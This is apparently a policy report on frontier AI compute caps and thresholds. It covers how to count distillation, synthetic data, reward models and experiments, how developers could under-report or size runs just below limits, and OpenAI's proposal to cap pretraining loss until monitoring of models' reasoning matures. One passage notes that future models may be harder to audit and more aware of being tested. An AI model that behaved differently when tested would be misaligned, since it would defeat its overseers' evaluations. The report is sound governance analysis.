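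The American laws add up the compute used to train a model, but may not make any company responsible for the total. They define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. But if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold, although neither company has used that much itself. The wording of the laws leaves it unclear whether either company has duties.

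The simplest way to apply a cap is to attach the total training compute to the model's weights. Anyone who trains the model further would inherit that total and add to it. The last company to train the model would be responsible for staying below the cap.

### Why a student can be cheap

A student model can need much less training compute than its teacher because the teacher's outputs contain more information than ordinary text. Text shows which token came next, but not which others would have been reasonable. After "she put the book on the", the text may continue with "table", while a teacher might give "table" a probability of 40%, "shelf" 25% and "floor" 10%. The student learns about all three from one example, whereas the teacher had to learn those probabilities from many.

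Developers can also train a student model on text that a teacher model generates, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Text gives the student less information per token than the teacher's probabilities would, but developers don't need access to those probabilities, so they can use a rival's model that is available only as a paid service.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% figure doesn't measure how much compute distillation saves, because a model trained from scratch with that much compute would also have matched some of BERT's performance. BERT was tiny by current standards, but distillation is common among today's leading developers. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models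 from a larger one called Behemoth.

### Three ways to count a teacher

Regulators could count only the student's training, add the compute for running the teacher, or add the teacher's whole training as well.

For token probabilities, the cost of running the teacher is easy to estimate. The teacher only makes a forward pass over each token (2 operations per parameter), while the student trains on it (6). If N_T and N_S are the numbers of parameters that the teacher and student use on each token, then

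compute to run the teacher / compute to train the student = 2N_T / 6N_S = N_T / 3N_S

If a teacher is ten times the student's size and processes all the same tokens, running it therefore takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student. For DistilBERT, which was 60% of the size of its teacher, BERT, the ratio is about 0.56. Counting the compute used to generate BERT's outputs would have raised DistilBERT's total from 3% of BERT's training compute to a little under 5%, and also counting BERT's training would have raised it to about 105%.

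A teacher with many students raises the question of whether they should share its compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and then makes 20 students, each of which takes 10^24 FLOP to train and another 10^24 to run the teacher. These are the possible totals for each student:

| Rule | Total for each student |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 10^24 FLOP |
| Add the running of the teacher | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
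| Add an equal share of the teacher's training | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Add all of the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP |

Under a cap, each student's total should include all of the teacher's training compute. A student doesn't become less capable because the teacher has other students, and if the teacher's compute were divided among them, the company could lower every student's total by making more of them. Counting it in full makes the 20 totals add up to far more compute than the company used, but this double counting does no harm because a cap limits how capable each model can be.

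Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" at least one of the Llama 4 models, training the teacher and student at the same time. The forward passes that taught the student could also be part of the teacher's own training. By the same reasoning, those passes should count in full for both models.

A serious drawback of the whole-teacher rule is that it also catches very weak students. A billion-parameter model that runs on a phone would have a total above 10^26 FLOP if its teacher had been trained with that much compute. Erben and colleagues object that nobody can work out how much of the compute used on one model turns into capability in another. That is a good reason to leave the teacher out of a trigger, because regulators can still examine the student, but a cap has to allow for the possibility that the student learned a lot. It could exempt the weakest students by ignoring the teacher when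 the student's own training used very little compute, for example less than the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

### When the teacher belongs to another company

Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft could know how many tokens GPT-4o generated, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so an outsider can only guess how much compute each token took. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers estimate the compute behind the queries they buy. It recommends counting all upstream compute by default, and calls the failure to do so a distillation loophole.

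Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total requires only one number from the company that trained the teacher. A rule wouldn't need even that number if it put the student in the same legal class as its teacher. An early version of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website did this by defining frontier models to include any model that a developer produced by distilling one. A small company would have needed to know only whether its teacher was a frontier model.

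New York later dropped that clause. The National Law Review had expected it to survive the 2026 amendments, but the final text contains only the Californian wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists three main changes and doesn't mention this one. The law now doesn't cover a student model trained with 10^25 FLOP, even if its teacher was trained with 10^27.

### Synthetic data and filtering

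Generating synthetic data can take a substantial share of a developer's compute. For phi-4, it was equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers unusually high. The share depends on how much of the generated text the developer keeps. If a fraction r survives, and the generator and student use N_G and N_S parameters per token, then

compute to generate a kept token / compute to train on it = N_G / (3r × N_S)

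If the generator is the same size as the student and 10% of the generated data is kept, generating the data takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on it. The European Commission would count all of this compute. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving synthetic data out of the compute count, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals include it. They don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data. They compare synthetic data to human writing, which has no compute total, and point out that nobody can reliably tell which model wrote a given text.

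These difficulties are real, but leaving out all reusable data would make a cap easy to evade. A developer could give one model a great deal of reinforcement learning, save its best solutions and train a second model on them. The second model would learn much of what the first had discovered, but none of the first model's compute would count toward the second's total. Generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both for AlphaGo Zero itself, because the moves depended on its current state.

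The Commission does not count publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A company could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues sensibly propose exempting openly available resources unless the developer recently released them itself.

Filtering training data adds less compute, but the amount grows with the size of the model that does the filtering. A model with 1 billion parameters that rates the quality of 100 trillion tokens uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2% of the EU's threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters would use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold before training began. The Commission doesn't mention filtering, so its general rule of counting whatever improves capabilities presumably applies.

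Developers also use models to create whole practice environments. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot did this for Kimi K2, using models to write tool specifications, tasks and marking schemes. A rule that covered only "synthetic text" could miss this.

### Reward models and safety training

A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train reward models. It doesn't mention the compute used to run them, which its general rule seems to include.

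Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a fixed reward model when its scores depend on the model being trained. They would count the compute used to train the reward model only if the two models improve each other during training. This distinction is reasonable for a trigger, but a cap should apply the same rule to reward models as to teacher models, because a developer can also use a lot of compute to build knowledge into a reward model and then pass that knowledge on through its scores.

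A cap that counts the compute used to make models safer could discourage that work, because developers would have less left for improving capability. The Commission exempts evaluations and adversarial testing, which don't improve the model. Casper and colleagues also want accounting that doesn't discourage developers from reducing risk. But Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

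Their own example suggests that an exemption is unnecessary. They calculated the compute for one stage of training that taught the research institute AllenAI's Tülu 405B to follow human preferences. The passes through the model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training, so counting that stage would have used almost none of the developer's allowance.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of total compute. This reduces paperwork under a trigger, but under a cap it would let a developer exceed the limit by up to a quarter, because the counted operations could use the whole allowance while making up only about 80% of the true total.

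### Merged models and discarded runs

Developers sometimes combine several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. The European Commission adds up the training compute of all the original models. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for any shared base model once, then add the compute for training unique to each model.

Erben and colleagues make an exception when a developer combines several models into a mixture-of-experts model, where they would count only the compute of the largest. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They reason that combining models adds little new capability, but concede that a developer could hide compute this way.

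A cap would give developers a strong reason to train branches of a model separately and then combine them. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a company could train a base model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and make ten branches, each with another 4 × 10^23. Each branch would be legal, with a total of 9 × 10^23. If only the largest branch counted, the combined model would be legal too, although its training used 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the compute from the base model and every branch probably overstates how capable the combined model is, but it removes the incentive to split training this way.

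Discarded experiments are the largest item that most rules ignore. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. The Commission leaves out compute that helps a model only through what people learn from it, and Aguirre leaves out trial models that people decide to discard. If these were included, a company's whole research programme would count towards each new model, and developers would have to decide which past experiments had influenced the model before they could calculate its total.

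Both exemptions depend on a human making the decision. If an AI system runs a thousand experiments, chooses the best method and uses it for the next model, the Commission's general rule and Aguirre's definition, read literally, would include all thousand experiments. As AI takes over more of the research, a growing part of each company's compute could have to be counted even if the rules don't change. Regulators should state explicitly whether such experiments count. Counting them would fit the purpose of a cap better, because an automated search of this kind is hard to distinguish from training.

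### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company distils a 50-billion-parameter student model from its own 500-billion-parameter teacher. Both models use all their parameters on every token.

| Item | Assumption | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student's pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Student's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Includes its own attempts | 1.0 × 10^24 |
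| Teacher's token probabilities | For 3 trillion of the student's tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic text | Teacher writes 2 trillion tokens; company keeps a quarter | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Filtering | 5-billion-parameter model reads 50 trillion tokens | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Running the reward model | Fixed amount | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the reward model | Fixed amount | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's training | 40 trillion tokens | 120 × 10^24 |
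| Experiments that staff discarded | Fixed amount | 8 × 10^24 |

The different rules give these totals:

| Rule | Items included | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and RAISE Act | Student's own training | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Also the teacher's probabilities and running the reward model | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines, if the company publishes the synthetic text | Also filtering | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
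| EU guidelines, if the synthetic text stays private | Also the synthetic text | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Aguirre | Also training the reward model and the teacher | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

The company could move below the EU's threshold by publishing a dataset, without changing the student. The largest total is 24 times the smallest, and nearly all of that difference comes from the teacher's training. For a model like this one, the rule for counting the teacher therefore matters far more than the rules for the other items.

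### Distillation by rival developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said the developers did this to improve their own models. Its figures don't show how much those models improved.

Even so, the figures show why counting the compute used to generate a teacher's outputs isn't enough. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and Claude used 200 billion parameters per token, both of which are guesses, generating all 16 million answers would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly an eight-hundredth of 10^25 FLOP and about 1% of the lowest proposed cap. Adding it would hardly change the student's total, even though the answers could reflect the results of a far larger training run.

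Counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate outputs can add a lot to the student's total when the teacher supplies probabilities for trillions of tokens, as in the worked example, but it adds little when a developer collects a small amount of valuable text, such as solutions to difficult problems. To cover both cases, a rule must either count the teacher's training compute or put the student in the same legal class as the teacher.

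Such a rule depends on knowing which model was the teacher. A company that collected outputs through fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to declare them. Legitimate developers don't disclose much either. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on data generated by other models, but disclosed little about how it built the model. An inspector would need access to the training data and purchase records, and might still have to infer the teacher from similarities in writing style.

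### Teachers that already exist

A cap on new training runs wouldn't remove existing models. The leading models of December 2026 took about a thousand times as much compute as the lowest proposed cap would allow, and developers could distill each of them into new models whose training stays under that cap.

DistilBERT gives a rough upper estimate of how much distillation could weaken a cap. If a student could always come close to its teacher with 3% of the compute, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow students nearly as capable as teachers trained with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That would shorten the cap's useful life by about three years if efficiency triples each year, or by a year and a half if it grows tenfold each year. The true reduction is probably smaller, because some of DistilBERT's performance didn't depend on a teacher.

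Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would effectively ban distilling any existing model above the cap. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already check the methods used in every declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so the coalition could refuse to approve distillation from existing models. Smaller runs would avoid this check, but a student trained with so little compute would probably be much weaker than its teacher.

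The ban would have to cover only deliberate use, because the public web already contains a lot of text generated by existing models and a developer can't remove it all. A workable rule might forbid developers from querying an old model for training data or using a dataset they know came from one, but allow ordinary web text.

Companies that sell access to their models could make secret distillation harder by withholding token probabilities, limiting how much text each customer can collect and checking who their customers are. None of this works for models with openly released weights, which anyone can run privately. Governments would have to assume that some developers will secretly train new models on the outputs of these open models, and lower the cap to allow for it.

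New models below the cap could also become teachers. A developer could train ten models in a row with 10^24 FLOP each, using each one to teach the next. If each model also learned something new, the last would have benefited from up to 10^25 FLOP of training. All ten would be legal if regulators counted only the compute used to train the student, or that plus the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Aguirre's method would stop the chain at the second model, because that model's total would include the compute used to train the first.

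If governments closed off both routes, methods might also improve more slowly than they have in recent years. Part of the measured fall in the compute needed for a given capability comes from developers training on the outputs of stronger models. Under a cap, nobody could legally train a stronger model to produce new outputs, so this source of progress would shrink as developers exhausted the gains from existing models.

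## What does a developer gain from a run sized just below the limit?

A developer that trains a model just below a compute limit gives up almost no capability and avoids the consequences of crossing it. Crossing a trigger would require some testing and reporting, while crossing a cap would make the model illegal.

### What the missing compute costs

If reducible loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.15, a run 10% below the limit has a reducible loss about 1.6% higher than a run at the limit. With the corrected exponent of 0.18, it is 1.9% higher. At around 10^25 FLOP, that raises the total loss by only about 0.1%.

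The table uses the corrected exponent. The scores come from Mertens and colleagues' finding that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The last column shows how long better methods would take to make up for the missing compute if efficiency triples each year.

| Size of the run, compared with the limit | Rise in reducible loss | Score, if a run at the limit gets 50% | Time to make up the difference |
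|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 49.9% | 3 days |
| 90% | 1.9% | 49.1% | 5 weeks |
| 70% | 6.6% | 46.9% | 4 months |
| 50% | 13% | 44.0% | 8 months |

Only developers planning runs slightly above a threshold are likely to be tempted to shrink them. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might trim it to below 10^25 to avoid the EU's stricter duties, but one planning 10^27 would have to give up 99% of its compute. If a company does trim its run, the regulator isn't automatically notified of that model but can still examine it after release.

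Many developers that would otherwise use more compute than a cap allows should comply by sizing their runs just below it. But if the cap is only slightly below the dangerous level, the resulting models will be nearly as dangerous as the forbidden ones. Developers will also look for ways to make their compute totals appear smaller, so measurement errors matter more.

### How accurately can anyone measure the total?

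The European Commission accepts both the hardware-based and the parameter-based estimates described earlier. Its hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's top speed in FLOP/s and U the share of that speed the chips achieve, known as utilisation.

Utilisation is usually the hardest part of the hardware formula to determine. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Thomson* (2026), written by the developers of two models of that name, uses the Commission's formula to put the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation used utilisation figures measured while training the smaller model, and the total was about 2.2 times as high as it would have been assuming 30%. The choice made no legal difference, because even 100% utilisation would have given a total of 7.1 × 10^23, far below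 the EU's 10^25 threshold.

The method used to estimate compute can matter when a run is close to the limit. The Swiss model in *Apertus* (2025) has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which its developers estimate took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. They say such a run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips, including overheads. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, would calculate about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly twice the developers' estimate and above the EU's threshold.

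The parameter-based method avoids this problem but can slightly underestimate compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess part of the information.

Some differences come from how the training program uses the chips. To save memory, the program can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work, but a simple measurement of chip activity would include it. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so training in an 8-bit format can halve the running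 time without lowering the total. An inspector who assumed a 16-bit format could then miss half the operations.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 10^25 FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer could honestly report 9.9 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 trigger, after using almost 1.3 × 10^25.

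Capability differs little across this band, since the corrected scaling law puts reducible loss only about a tenth lower at the top than at the bottom. The bigger concern is that a developer near the limit can choose whichever reasonable assumptions give the lowest compute total. A cap could deal with this by applying to the top of the error range. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a 30% margin, a developer could then plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

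Deliberate under-reporting is harder to catch. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report estimates from both methods, and would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. A developer near a limit could understate its total by half and still easily pass that test. They also suggest comparing the reports with energy use and cloud companies' records, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The last check is also rough. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

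### When must a developer notify the regulator?

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 trigger or learning that its model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before starting the main pretraining run, so the notice may be due before that run begins. A developer whose estimate is below the trigger doesn't have to notify, but must track its compute for as long as it develops the model.

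Erben and colleagues looked at when a developer would know enough to make this estimate. The developer has a rough parameter count one to three months before training and results from trial runs two to six weeks before. It settles the final configuration and commits the chips a few days to two weeks before the start. They recommend notification at that last point, when the estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute.

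A pretraining run just below the limit is less attractive than it looks from the loss figures, because the developer's later training also counts toward the limit. Pretraining a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP leaves only 10^24 FLOP for later training. That is a tenth of the total allowed, whereas the best share for reinforcement learning under the rough formula was a quarter. A developer that plans to keep improving its model has to start well below the limit or accept that it will cross it later.

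Under a cap, a developer that stayed just below the limit couldn't cross it later, and a notice sent after a run had exceeded the limit would be too late to prevent the violation. Developers would need approval before training, and monitoring during it, as in Scher and colleagues' proposal.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class received extra questions. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful here because employees may know that a declared compute total is false.

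### Do models cluster below the existing lines?

Economists have measured this kind of behaviour in France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen compared the number of firms of each size with the smooth pattern they would expect without those laws. They found too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. From the size of these differences, they estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

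The same test for AI would check for more models than expected just below 10^25 FLOP and fewer than expected just above it. The pattern should also appear only after developers knew about the law. Even then, a cluster in the reported totals could come from developers misstating their compute rather than using less of it.

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 shows no shortage of models just above 10^25 FLOP. It includes 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least that much compute, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of these estimates are between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25. If the 23 models with estimates below 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^25 to the largest of them, only two or three would fall in that range.

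The list is weak evidence that developers weren't avoiding the threshold. One of the six models, Inflection-2.5, is included by assumption. Its developer's comparison with GPT-4 implied about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the figure because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used 10^25. That predecessor came out before EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began only in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The list therefore mostly covers a period when developers had little reason to stay below the threshold.

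The list leaves out models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so it can't show whether models cluster just below that threshold. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they are above it. Well-documented models fairly close to the threshold include Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Apertus, which took 6.74 × 10^24.

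Developers may land just below the limit without aiming for it. They often build models with about 70 billion parameters, and by 2024 several were training on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that much data takes between 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Cost could also explain why Apertus stopped below the limit. Its main run took around 6 million chip-hours, and reaching 10^25 FLOP at the same efficiency would have taken almost 3 million more.

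The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether developers deliberately sized runs to fall just below the limit. Epoch AI considers its "Confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its "Speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. A model with a confident estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

There is even less evidence around 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has no estimates between 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4. This gap around the American line is uncertain, because the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute that Mertens and colleagues used is more than 60 times as high, well above the line. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The federal reporting rule had ended a month earlier, so xAI probably did much of the training while the rule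 was in force. xAI evidently didn't train a smaller model to avoid the duty to report.

Developers occasionally say whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic then told Mollick that the model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

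The statement isn't evidence that Anthropic sized the model to stay below the American threshold. Epoch AI used the stated cost to estimate that training took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The central estimate is a third of the threshold, and no American compute threshold was in force when the model was released. Cost is a more likely explanation for the model's size, though Anthropic's statement isn't enough to confirm it.

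The public data can't show whether developers have deliberately kept models just below either threshold. The Commission could find out more easily, because developers of general-purpose models, apart from most open-source ones, must document their training compute and give the figure to the AI Office on request. With figures from before and after August 2025, the Commission could run much the same test as the French study, although it would still have few models to work with.

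### Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips

The closest documented case of deliberate sizing involves chips rather than models. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both high processing power and the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was publicly offering the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 by reducing the exchange rate of the more powerful H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

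Nvidia's motive is clear, because it said openly that the A800 met the new export rules. The modified chips were still very useful for training. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

The government took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought both chips under the restrictions, and added a test of processing power relative to chip area. It also created a band below the main limit in which exporters had to notify the government before selling certain chips to China. One boundary of that band was a processing score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 as well, but agreed that summer to grant licences.

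Nvidia could easily avoid the first rule because it could change one feature without reducing processing power. A developer that lowers its real training compute loses some capability unless it finds better methods. It may, however, be able to lower the official total by moving work into categories that the rules don't count, which is closer to what Nvidia did. Nvidia's case also shows how quickly a company can respond to a published limit when sales in a large market depend on it.

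### Which remedies would work?

The EU deals with models just below its trigger mainly through the European Commission's power to designate them as systemic-risk models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, and the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the trigger. But the Commission would first have to accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model, and under its guidelines, models limited to narrow tasks usually don't qualify.

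Staying just below a trigger is less useful when the Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact, because a developer can't be sure of escaping the duties. But designation takes time, and the duties begin only once the Commission informs the developer. Under a cap, a similar power would take effect too late to prevent the training.

A monitored band is better suited to a cap because inspectors see the run before and during training. The band has to be wide, or developers will move below it, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. If the band started 30% below the cap, avoiding it would raise a model's reducible loss by less than 7%. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a developer could avoid monitoring only by cutting compute to a hundredth of the cap, which would make its model's reducible loss about 2.3 times as high. Few developers that wanted the best legal model would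 accept that increase.

Setting several thresholds, with more duties at each one, could also reduce the gain from stopping just below any of them. A regulator might require documentation at 10^23 FLOP, basic safety tests at 10^24 and outside evaluation at 10^25, so that a slightly smaller run would avoid only one set of duties. Kumar and Manning likewise suggest matching duties more closely to a model's risk. But more thresholds would mean more disputes over measurement, and they would not remove the abrupt change at a cap, above which training is forbidden.

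Governments can deal with that step by setting the cap far enough below the estimated danger level. The extra margin needed for honest measurement errors is small compared with the roughly 30-fold margin suggested earlier for unusually efficient developers. Lowering the cap by a factor of 1.3 would cover the error that the Commission accepts, and lowering it by a factor of two would cover the largest difference that Erben and colleagues report between the two methods. If efficiency triples each year, less than eight months of progress would offset the factor of two. Neither reduction would protect against a developer that hides most of its compute, so inspectors would still need access to the run itself.

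## Would a limit on pretraining loss serve better than a limit on compute?

A limit on pretraining loss would fix the worst weakness of a compute cap, because developers couldn't get around the loss limit by finding better pretraining methods. But it would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted, developers could easily distort the measurement, and outsiders would find it harder to check than a compute cap. The two limits fail in different ways, so combining them would work better than using either alone.

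### What OpenAI proposed

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" based on log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal.

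Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Models at that level should also be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives OpenAI's latest figures as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If loss falls at the rate METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 after about four. At the slower rate of 2022 to 2025, reaching that range would take roughly one and a half to two and a half years.

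The case for using loss is that it summarises a model's general ability in one number. Loss can keep falling after models reach the top of a benchmark, and it may provide early evidence of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so if a new base model crosses the limit, they can stop before training it to act as an agent.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, name four difficulties that Pachocki concedes:

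- It is hard to compare loss between companies.
- A loss figure isn't tied to any test result that tells a developer what to do.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

Without a known way to translate loss into test results, someone setting a loss limit would still have to guess where danger begins, as with a compute cap. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, which makes a further fall hard to interpret. A drop of 0.03 is a larger step if little of the remaining loss can be removed than if most of it can.

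The proposal is only an outline. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly replied to critics that it was not a specific rule and that the measurement would be easy to adjust.

### Better methods count against the limit

A fixed compute cap lets developers keep every gain in efficiency. By the corrected scaling law, if pretraining becomes three times as efficient in a year, a run with the same compute ends with an 18% lower reducible loss. Under a loss limit, the developer would have to cut its compute to a third. The limit therefore works like a compute cap that falls automatically at each developer's own rate of improvement. Regulators wouldn't have to estimate that rate, and an unusually efficient developer would have no advantage.

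A limit on loss would also remove much of the dispute over what compute to count. If a student model learns to predict text better by imitating a teacher, the student's loss reflects the improvement, however much compute the teacher used. The loss also reflects the effects of filtering data and generating synthetic text, provided they make the model better at predicting the test text.

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI gives a strong reason to prefer a limit on loss to a limit on compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan repeated this and argued that efficiency has improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of capability than loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer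 could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even with no limit on its pace of research.

The disclosure doesn't fit EconoTimes' figure of around 10^27 FLOP for the leading models of December 2026. The disclosure is better evidence for Claude because it comes from the company that trained the models, although Anthropic gave no figures for individual models and may not have counted compute used for synthetic data or teacher models. If matching the frontier takes less than 10^26 FLOP and efficiency improves tenfold a year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep developers from matching it for less than two years, rather than the three years implied by EconoTimes' figure. Many of the best Claude models could also fall below the compute threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

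### Similar losses, very different scores

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but opposes using loss alone as the limit. The main evidence is a comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives some of the scores and losses that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. Each company measured loss on its own data, so the OpenAI losses can't be compared with the Claude losses.

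| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
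| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

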